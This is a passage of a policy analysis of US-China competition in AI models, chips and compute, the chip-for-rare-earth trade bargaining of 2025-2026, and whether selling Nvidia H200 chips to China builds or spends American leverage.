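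These estimates mostly measure different things. The three-month estimate is for the newest Chinese model on a general index, the six-to-seven-month estimate is for a skill in which American models had recently pulled away, and the eight-month estimate is for an older model on partly secret tests. For December 2026, a lead of three to seven months seems a fair estimate, with the higher end applying to hacking and perhaps to unfamiliar work. Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said in August that he would not be surprised if Chinese models began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to The Straits Times. They had not done so by early December, when Fable 5.2 was at 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi.

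These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. This applies to Chinese labs too, but American labs have far more compute to use on models they do not sell, so the true gap is more likely to be larger than smaller. No one knows how much larger, so if Chinese leaders are talking because they fear the American lead in models, they are reacting partly to something they cannot measure.

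### Compute and chips

Analysts compare chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a sense of the largest sites by examining a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye bought satellite photographs, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out how much computing equipment those units could cool. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

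Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They searched for larger Chinese sites and found just two likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

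Comparing the two countries takes broader figures than comparing individual sites. Bogaart and colleagues tracked where the world's AI compute has gone, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of all kinds. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also provides broader figures.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
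| Share of world AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Compute at one large site, in H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million | Horinger: 81,000 | 14 |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | Nvidia: 5.9 million | Huawei: 1.5 million | 4 |
| Compute of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | about 25 |
| Data-centre power, all uses, end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts | 2.3 |

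China is much closer to the United States in data-centre power than in compute, so it mainly lacks chips. Electricity is a Chinese strength, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast programme of new power generation that could help narrow the gap.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. A more immediate problem is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total use a slower kind of memory.

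These on-paper comparisons omit some factors that help Huawei and others that hurt it. Huawei connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip, but its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Things may have improved since. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950s in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). If each is equivalent to half an H100, together they would roughly match Horinger's computing power.

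China can be only months behind the United States in models with a seventh of the compute because a follower can train a good model with much less compute than the leader used. By Epoch's estimates, which are rough for the American models, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released it less than six months later, and came within two points of it on the Capabilities Index. A shortage of compute hurts more when a company has to run experiments or serve customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not meet the demand, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

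RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. Chinese models have not quite caught up on most of the measures above, and the prediction about compute has held up better.

### How the lead leaks

China gets some of the benefit of American models and chips despite the restrictions, in part through distillation. The US government alleged such copying in April 2026, before Trump's summit in Beijing, and again in September, before Xi's summit in Washington. China denies both accusations. The second time, law enforcement officials said the six accused companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", The Straits Times reported. That is a weaker charge than saying Beijing directed the copying.

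Nobody has shown publicly how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If much of it does, the United States would find it hard to widen its lead in models, because Chinese developers could learn from the better answers of each improved American model that goes on sale. But developers that depend on copying will find it hard to overtake the models they copy.

Trade data suggest that smugglers also moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At Epoch's rough price of $40,000 each, $3 billion would buy 75,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or nearly 190,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than twice Horinger's capacity, but less than 1% of what Nvidia will produce this year. The real number is probably lower, because buyers also pay for servers and the smugglers' fees.

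Chinese companies can also rent American chips that stay outside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that, as of May 2026, no rule capped how much compute a customer could use remotely, even on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. It also reports no known case of a cloud provider telling the public or the US government how much Chinese customers were using. The national figures above count chips where they are installed, so China's total excludes the compute its companies rent abroad. The seven-to-one lead in compute could be considerably smaller in practice.

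### Who uses whose models

American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models, as Al Jazeera noted, so the United States also depends on China to some extent. Companies can run these models without sending any data back to the developer, as AISI points out, and they often save money. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that wants an American open-weight model has to accept a weaker one. On Raschka's measure, the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, and China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

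Worldwide adoption is hard to measure because nobody can count how often people run a model they have downloaded. Everlyn and colleagues give 345 million monthly users for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, but that kind of figure leaves out every company running Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM on its own machines. Those companies, some of them American, supply computing power that Moonshot and Z.ai lack, which helps Chinese models spread.

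This dependence gives Beijing only modest leverage. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new weights, but it could not withdraw those already published, and American users could switch to Ergo or pay more for a closed model. China would also lose the influence it gains by supplying cheap models worldwide.

### What Washington could withhold, and for how long

American companies already restrict access to their best models in China. On current estimates, this denies China a given level of ability for perhaps three to seven months, until a Chinese company offers something similar. Offering access to American models therefore gives the United States little leverage in a negotiation. A company could protect its lead for longer by not selling a new model at all, but it would lose the revenue.

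Washington could cut off China's access to rented compute fairly quickly if it wrote and enforced a rule for overseas data centres. How much that would hurt China depends on how much it rents, which nobody knows.

Advanced chips, and the memory and machines needed to make them, are the only large American advantage that is also a chokepoint. This advantage depends on foreign suppliers, since the best chips come from Taiwan and much of the memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, largely because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and is unlikely to produce its own before then. Even if China expanded its memory production eighteenfold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make at most 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

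But US leverage depends on what China needs, which isn't determined only by how it compares with Nvidia. Eighteen million H100-equivalents would be twenty times what Huawei is making now. China could still be far behind in 2030 but have enough chips of its own that an American offer to sell it more would be worth much less. Based on Epoch's figures, China's dependence should be greatest in 2027 and 2028, after its stockpiled memory runs out and before Chinese factories can replace it.

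## How did AI chips and rare earths come to be traded against each other?

Before 2025, American officials usually said that chip controls protected national security and were not negotiable. Between April and October 2025 they imposed three new technology controls, then withdrew or suspended all three while bargaining with China, mainly to get rare earths. None had been in force for more than fourteen weeks. In return, China suspended its newest rare-earth rules but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, and the two governments have argued since about whether enough rare earths are arriving.

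### From ZTE to "as large of a lead as possible"

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE for seven years. ZTE had admitted to illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and Commerce said the company had then lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE halted most of its operations within weeks. Twenty-seven days after the ban, Trump announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, and he soon described this as part of a larger trade deal. ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and Commerce lifted the ban in July.

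The ZTE ban was a punishment for breaking the law, so a bigger fine could plausibly replace it. President Joe Biden's administration gave chip controls a purpose that was much harder to satisfy with concessions. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The October 2022 controls followed three weeks later. If the aim is the largest possible lead, nothing China could do would make the controls unnecessary. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, agreed in Beijing in 2023 to exchange information about export controls, but said she would explain the rules, not negotiate over them.

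China retaliated against US chip controls by restricting metal exports, but this did not get any of the controls lifted. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 2 December 2024 Washington tightened its chip controls again, and the next day Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States.

### Four deals in 2025

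The table shows the time from the first hostile move to the deal. Both governments would dispute parts of the second column, since each describes its own measures as a response to something earlier.

| Deal | Who moved first | What each side wanted | What each side gave | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 12 May | United States, with new tariffs on 2 April. China answered on 4 April with tariffs and rare-earth licensing | Both: lower tariffs. United States: rare earths | Both: tariff cuts of 115 percentage points. China: a promise to suspend or remove its other countermeasures | 40 days |
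| London, 10 June | Disputed. China was slow to issue licences, and on 13 May the United States warned companies against using Huawei chips | United States: magnets. China: chip-design software, jet-engine parts, student visas | China: magnet licences. United States: an end to the restrictions it had added in May | 28 days |
| H20 reversal, 14 July | United States, with a restriction on 9 April | China: looser chip controls. United States: magnets, by one official's account | United States: a promise of H20 licences. China: nothing new that either side announced | 96 days |
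| Busan, 30 October | United States, with the Affiliates Rule on 29 September. China answered on 9 October | United States: rare earths, soybean sales, action on fentanyl. China: lower tariffs, no Affiliates Rule | United States: the rule suspended for a year, tariffs cut by 10 points. China: its October rules suspended for a year, soybean purchases | 31 days |

China imposed its rare-earth licensing in April in response to US tariffs, before Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Two days after Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, China matched it and began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 9 April, Washington told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier American limits. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese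 supercomputers.

China's licensing quickly caused shortages in the United States. Chinese customs data show that magnet shipments there fell to 46 tonnes in May, a small fraction of the usual monthly amount, and Ford shut a car factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. China kept its licensing system and issued few licences after the Geneva talks, although American negotiators had come home believing they had solved the problem. On 30 May Trump accused China of violating the agreement. By then Washington had stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said he would revoke Chinese students' visas.

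These new restrictions gave the Americans something to withdraw in London. They let the students back in, which *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called a sharp pivot from Rubio's announcement a week earlier. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expected the truce to be temporary. Magnet shipments rose to 353 tonnes in June, and Washington restored access to the software in early July. Reuters reported at the time that China had made no promise about the specialised magnets in fighter jets and missiles, and that its negotiators appeared to be tying these to the American ban on the most advanced AI chips.

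#### The H20 reversal

Bessent told Congress in June 2025 that Washington would not ease controls on AI chips in exchange for rare earths. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license sales of its H20 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC the next day that the administration had included the sales in the trade deal on rare-earth magnets, and Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that he had used in Geneva and London.

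Their account may be true, but magnet shipments had already recovered strongly in June, so either China delivered its side of the deal before receiving the H20 or the US did not need to offer the chip to get the magnets. The administration may instead have decided to sell the H20 for commercial reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days earlier, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers from turning to Huawei. In that case, the administration would still have had a strong incentive to describe the sale as a concession made in exchange for magnets.

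#### The subsidiaries rule and the October crisis

September's Affiliates Rule addressed a gap in the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies. A listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. Under the rule, any company at least 50% owned by listed firms would face the same restrictions as its owners. That would have affected thousands of Chinese companies, according to The Wire China.

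China's response ten days later went much further than its April licensing. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) explains that it covered foreign products if Chinese content made up as little as 0.1% of their value. A German company selling a motor to a Korean one could have needed Beijing's permission. Officials were to review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses, so China was claiming a say over the equipment behind the American lead in compute. The rules closely resembled those Washington had long applied to foreign goods with American content.

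Baskaran saw China's October rules as a way to gain leverage before Trump and Xi met. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. Three weeks later, at Busan, the two governments suspended both the Affiliates Rule and the October rules for a year (Caixin, *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains*, 2025). The Wire China (2025) wrote that China's restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its own controls. Before the meeting, Trump said he might discuss Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, with Xi, but afterwards he said they had not come up.

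### What did China promise at Busan?

The two governments described the deal differently. Washington said that China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on critical minerals, including those from April. China announced only that it would suspend the measures of 9 October. American descriptions have since become more modest. In May 2026 the White House wrote that China would address shortages of certain rare earths. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interpreted the change as implicit acceptance that the April licensing would stay. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told S&P Global (2026) the same. He was also puzzled that the American list included neodymium, which China had not restricted in April and which he did not think was scarce elsewhere. By September the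 White House's stated goal was for shipments to "return to appropriate levels" (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

China's magnet shipments to the US have only partly recovered from their low in May 2025. They were 22% lower in the twelve months to April 2026 than in the previous twelve, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. In the first part of 2026, they were 20% below the average for 2022 to 2024, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026). In August, a month before Xi's visit to Washington, China sent 512 tonnes, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

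Newsroom America (2026) reported in November that Baskaran and a colleague, Max Martin, found a much larger drop, with US rare-earth imports nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions. The two figures probably differ because they count different things. The United States gets most of its rare earths inside finished magnets and imported only trace amounts of some of the restricted metals even before the restrictions, so imports of the materials themselves could fall 75% while magnet imports fell about 20%.

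Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that over the six months it examined after Busan, China exported 33.2 million kilograms of magnets to the world, more than in the same months of any of the previous four years, while the United States received less than in any of them. Imports into Europe also recovered, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Weak demand could explain some of the American shortfall, but American buyers would have to be very unusual for it to explain the whole pattern. The pattern is what one would expect if officials in Beijing were using licences to keep the United States short, though China says it approves civilian orders that follow its rules.

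China lifted its ban on gallium sales to the United States after the Busan summit, but exporters still needed the licences it had introduced in 2023, and few shipments followed. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*.

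Licensing suits this kind of pressure because it is deniable. A ban is public, so Washington could call it a breach, but officials who are slow to issue licences can always say they are still checking the paperwork. Global Trade Alert also pointed out that a promise to restore the earlier rules need not restore the earlier quantities.

### China's countermeasures of June 2026

The Pentagon keeps a public list of companies it believes support China's military. On 8 June 2026 it added dozens of companies, including the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu. On 22 June, China put ten American entities on its export control list.

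Eight of the ten US entities work in defence, aerospace, drones and related technology, including Oshkosh Defense, Ball Aerospace and Red Cat Holdings. The other two are MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which Washington is relying on for its own rare-earth supply. Under the order, reported in Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), Chinese exporters may no longer send dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to any of the ten, and no one else in the world may pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to them. Companies had to stop shipments already under way, but they can apply to China's commerce ministry if they have a special need. The same day, China's finance ministry barred government agencies from buying the products of 46 American firms, including subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and Raytheon.

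*US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) called the export controls one of the most significant escalations since Busan. Analysts who spoke to Kok (2026) for *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* considered the controls measured. American law already stops companies like Lockheed from selling weapons to Beijing, so the procurement ban costs them little. China also spared Nvidia and the other large chipmakers. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore noted that the listed companies do not depend much on China. He took the choice of targets as a signal that Beijing knows where the critical parts of the new American supply chain are.

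MP Materials owns the only active US rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass, California, which produces more than a tenth of the world's output. Until 2025 its only customer was Shenghe Resources, a Chinese company that also owned 7.7% of MP Materials. The Pentagon then became MP Materials' largest shareholder. In January 2026 the US government bought 10% of another company, USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* called the listing largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but predicted higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects. If that is right, the listing is more useful to Beijing than its modest scale suggests, because each month of delay is another month in which the United States has to buy from China.

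A White House official said the listing confirmed that Chinese suppliers are unreliable, according to China Money Network's *China’s Export Restrictions on U.S. Rare Earth Companies Confirm ‘Unreliable Entity’ Assessment* (2026). The next day in New York, Bessent warned that attempts to weaponise supply chains would bring retaliation. In the same speech, he made his remark that China is talking because America is ahead. The Chinese news site ifeng reported the remark next to the news of the listing in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026).

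### Two more months

The Busan truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Bessent announced that the two governments would extend it to 10 January 2027 while they tried to reach a larger agreement. He said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

Both sides put the extension into law on 9 November. Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The notice cites the national-security law behind the rule but does not explain why the danger can wait until January. China extended its waivers for critical minerals and its suspensions of a 24% tariff on American goods and of special fees on American ships, as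 The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reported. It also continued to suspend its measures against 11 American firms on one blacklist and 16 on another. China had listed the same numbers of firms on 4 April 2025, so the listings of June 2026 appear to fall outside the truce.

American courts had struck down many of the tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025, and China's tariff commission noted that Washington planned to replace them under another law. The commission warned that China would adjust its own tariffs depending on what the United States did. The rulings weakened the American position, because tariff relief was a large part of what Washington had given at Busan, and it cannot offer Beijing relief from tariffs that courts have already cancelled.

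Three days before the two extensions, Bessent and Greer told He Lifeng that China must carry out its Busan commitments on minerals and farm goods immediately, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). The extensions went ahead anyway. On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington added a new kind of chip control. It covers remote access to advanced American chips in third countries, a gap that had let Chinese companies rent compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who leads the trade talks with China, therefore runs one of the two bodies that wrote it, which makes it easier for Chinese officials to think that this control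 is negotiable too.

Trump and Xi did not agree in Shenzhen to extend the pact again. Greer said on 20 November that China would have to ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider an extension, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

### Did the controls buy anything?

One reading of this history is that export controls gave Washington something to trade. The London talks are the best evidence for this. Washington cut off sales of chip-design software to China in May, China licensed more magnet exports in June, and Washington allowed the software sales to resume in July. Washington gave up little, because it had allowed those sales until May. If it had refused on principle to bargain over technology, it would have had to offer something else for the magnets, probably lower tariffs.

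But the United States got part of the supply that American companies had been buying without difficulty until April. The same is true of the soybeans, which China had bought in large quantities before the trade war. Over 2025 the United States traded away three technology controls and granted a good deal of tariff relief, yet ended with fewer magnets than it had at the start, under a new Chinese licensing system. China's retaliation hurt the United States at least as much as Washington's threats hurt China.

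China knew about its own chokepoint well before there were any chip controls, so the other reading, that American controls taught Beijing to use it, needs some correction. China appears to have held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and the tariffs, not the chip controls, set off the licensing of April 2025. But Beijing does seem to have taken its method from Washington. Its October 2025 rules reached foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, and its June 2026 list bound companies all over the world, both features of American export law. In Farrell and Newman's account, a government needs a licensing agency and legal reach to turn its position in a network into a weapon, and China now has both. Between 2023 and 2026 it put controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials, according to *Dismantling China’s Supply-Chain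 Weapon* (Teer 2026).

The second reading explains more, though I would put the lesson later than its supporters usually do, because China learned most from Washington's retreats. In October 2025 it saw Washington drop a rule covering thousands of Chinese companies within six weeks of the rule taking effect. After that, answering the Pentagon's list with a list of its own was an obvious thing to try. Some analysts told Down To Earth right after Busan that the truce may have tilted in Beijing's favour. A year later, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that other analysts judged Trump had gained little from three summits while Xi's position had strengthened.

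China has won only limited concessions this way. In the four deals of 2025, Washington rolled back only controls that it had added that year. The 2022 ban on the best chips and the restrictions on chipmaking machines stayed in place. Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales did loosen the older controls, but neither government has published a trade deal that includes it.

### How soon could either side manage without the other?

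A shortage of magnets stops a factory within weeks, as it did at Ford, while a shortage of AI chips slows training and keeps customers waiting. Nothing in China had to close when the H20 became unavailable. So even if both countries took equally long to replace what they lack, China could wait more easily during a crisis. American reserves are also small. Lockheed Martin said in May 2025 that it had enough rare earths only for the rest of that year, and government stockpiles would cover only weeks of defence demand, according to The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank.

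The United States is trying to build a complete supply chain for rare earth magnets, from mining to manufacturing, which CSIS expects to take "years, not months". USA Rare Earth planned to start making magnets in Oklahoma late in 2026 and to open its Texas mine in 2028. MP Materials intends to begin commissioning a second magnet factory in 2028, which would bring its capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, China shipped 22,600 tonnes of magnets to the United States between January 2023 and April 2026, or about 6,800 tonnes a year. By tonnage, MP Materials' planned capacity alone would be enough to replace these imports before the end of the decade.

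But the factories will need refined metal, and China still refines nearly 90% of the world's rare earths. Alvin Camba of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told the South China Morning Post that refining, the middle stage of the supply chain, is the real American bottleneck because the United States is uncompetitive in technology, skilled labour and price. China has built up its chemists and engineers over thirty years of state support. The heavy rare earths that let magnets work at high temperatures are likely to be the last thing the United States can supply for itself.

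American officials are still asking for rare earths, even though the pause has already run out once. Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* reported in October 2026 that both the Pentagon and commercial manufacturers were still feeling the restrictions. The Prospect Foundation was therefore too optimistic when it argued, during the first year of the truce, that China's leverage was at its peak and already fading because new plants in the United States and allied countries would begin operating before the pause ran out.

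American dependence on Chinese rare earths should last until about 2028, and longer for the heavy ones, overlapping with the years when China most needs foreign chips. For roughly the next two years, each government can therefore do the other a great deal of harm, and each knows its leverage will shrink after that. Washington can reduce its dependence by paying above the market price for magnets made elsewhere. China will find it harder to replace foreign chips because the best chipmaking machines are not for sale to it. American leverage over chips should therefore outlast Chinese leverage over rare earths, if Washington can avoid trading it away while it still depends on China.

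### Was AI governance ever part of a deal?

None of the published terms of these exchanges made chips or rare earths conditional on cooperation over AI risks. China came closest to linking them at the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when its delegation complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, but the Biden administration kept the restrictions out of the discussion. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons that November without any change to the chip controls, which Washington tightened two weeks later.

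In 2025 the two governments bargained over AI only as a traded good. The published terms of Geneva, London and Busan cover tariffs, minerals, soybeans, ships and fentanyl. In September 2026 the same summit, and largely the same negotiators, produced both the incident channel and the truce extension. But neither government said it had traded one for the other, and *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* treats the AI dialogue as a separate area. The two sides may have reached a private understanding, but if so, it did not get Washington the rare earths it was asking for.

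Washington might have offered concessions on the H20 and the Affiliates Rule in return for an AI safety agreement, but it used both for other purposes. It still has the remote-access rule and the older chip controls to bargain with. The truce runs out on 10 January, and Greer has named rare-earth shipments as the condition for extending it.

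## Does selling AI chips to China build leverage or spend it?

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan truce, Trump announced that he had told Xi the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the sales. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. A year later the arrangement had nearly ended. Beijing had kept most of the chips out of mainland China, Nvidia had stopped shipping them, and neither government had announced any concession on AI governance in return.

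### What Washington allowed

The Commerce Department put the decision into its rules on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had refused almost every application to send such chips to China. Under the new policy they judge applications case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

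TPP of an H200 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The limit is well above that but only slightly above the figure for the MI325X, a competing chip from the American company AMD. In *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, Loveless names both chips as examples of what companies could now hope to sell.

The conditions are strict. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users, and the buyer must have procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires the seller to certify that the exports will not delay any American orders. Applications to export to Chinese companies' operations outside China still face a presumption of denial.

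The testing requirement also lets Washington collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. Because they must stop there for testing, Washington can charge the 25% as an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a tariff on imports avoids that ban, at least formally.

### How much compute is an H200 worth?

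An H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory, so counting it as one H100-equivalent slightly understates its performance. By that count, it is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, about twice as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 950, and 40% as powerful as Nvidia's B300. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would not have a chip to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

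How much the sales add to Chinese compute depends on how many chips arrive, and the reports are hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 H200s. But two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

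| Quantity | H200s | Share of Huawei's 2026 output, by compute | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output, by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delivery to one large Chinese internet company | 10,000 | 1% | 0.04% |
| What $2.4 billion would buy | about 90,000 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | 68% | 2.6% |

At the same price, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of them as sales, or it counted them in earlier quarters, or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is right and all the chips were sold under the January rule, the volume cap implies that Nvidia had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American users.

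The difference between the bottom two rows matters. Moving 600,000 H200s from Nvidia's total to China's would reduce the ratio of Nvidia's output to China's new supply from about 26 to 1 to about 15 to 1, while moving 90,000 would reduce it only to about 24 to 1. Even the larger shipment would take very little of the United States' own compute, so the seller could easily underrate what the chips are worth to a buyer who has so few.

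### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, made the best-known case for selling. It has four premises:

1. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips and will buy them if they can.
2. Once developers have written their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, it is expensive for them to move to another company's chips.
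3. Money and engineering effort that go to Nvidia do not go to Huawei, so Huawei improves more slowly.
4. China therefore goes on needing something that Washington can cut off.

The first two are well supported, for example by DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its trouble with Huawei's chips. Huang could also point to the market share Nvidia lost when Washington restricted sales. He said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure.

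The third premise is much weaker, at least for now. Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei only if Huawei has chips it could have sold instead. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and access to good factories, not customers. If it can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales cost it little revenue, and China ends up with more chips. That could change towards the end of the decade if Chinese memory production grows enough for Huawei to need the customers Nvidia would be taking.

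Even if all four premises held, the leverage would take effect slowly. H200s already in China would keep working for years after a cut-off, so Washington could only stop Chinese companies from buying more. A cut-off would also give Beijing a reason to find other suppliers, as Washington found with ZTE. The argument is a better case for keeping Nvidia dominant and earning money from China than for selling chips to gain bargaining leverage.

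### The case that sales spend the lead

Critics in Congress base their argument on the shortage. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected in December 2025 that the H200 was far better than anything China could make and would strengthen China's military. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June contains the critics' first premise, though it is about chip controls in general, not the H200. It would have Congress declare that AI is changing the balance of power and that "protecting America's semiconductor advantage is essential to national security".

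The critics' second premise is that Chinese companies would use the H200s in addition to Huawei's chips, not in place of them, which contradicts Huang's third. Judging by the evidence about memory, the critics are right for 2026 and probably for 2027. They conclude that each sale reduces the American lead in compute, and therefore Washington's leverage.

A chip sale can be too small to matter in the AI race and still be a poor bargain for Washington. Selling 90,000 chips hardly changes the US lead, but it relieves some of China's chip shortage, and that relief is what Washington would have to offer in a negotiation. If the companies that most urgently need chips get them first, the early sales give away more leverage per chip than the later ones.

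Critics who care mainly about military uses object to what China would do with the chips, so they would oppose the sale even if the US got something in return.

### The case for selling only at a price

A third position accepts that chips help China but proposes getting something in return. Sebastian Mallaby, for example, suggests that Washington consider loosening chip rules in exchange for cooperation on AI safety. Such a trade can work only if Beijing badly wants the chips and doesn't expect to get them anyway, if Beijing's concession is worth more to Washington than the harm the chips do, and if neither side can take the benefits and then break the deal.

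The December decision did not meet the second requirement. Trump announced the sales first and attached no AI governance measure, so China lost nothing by refusing one.

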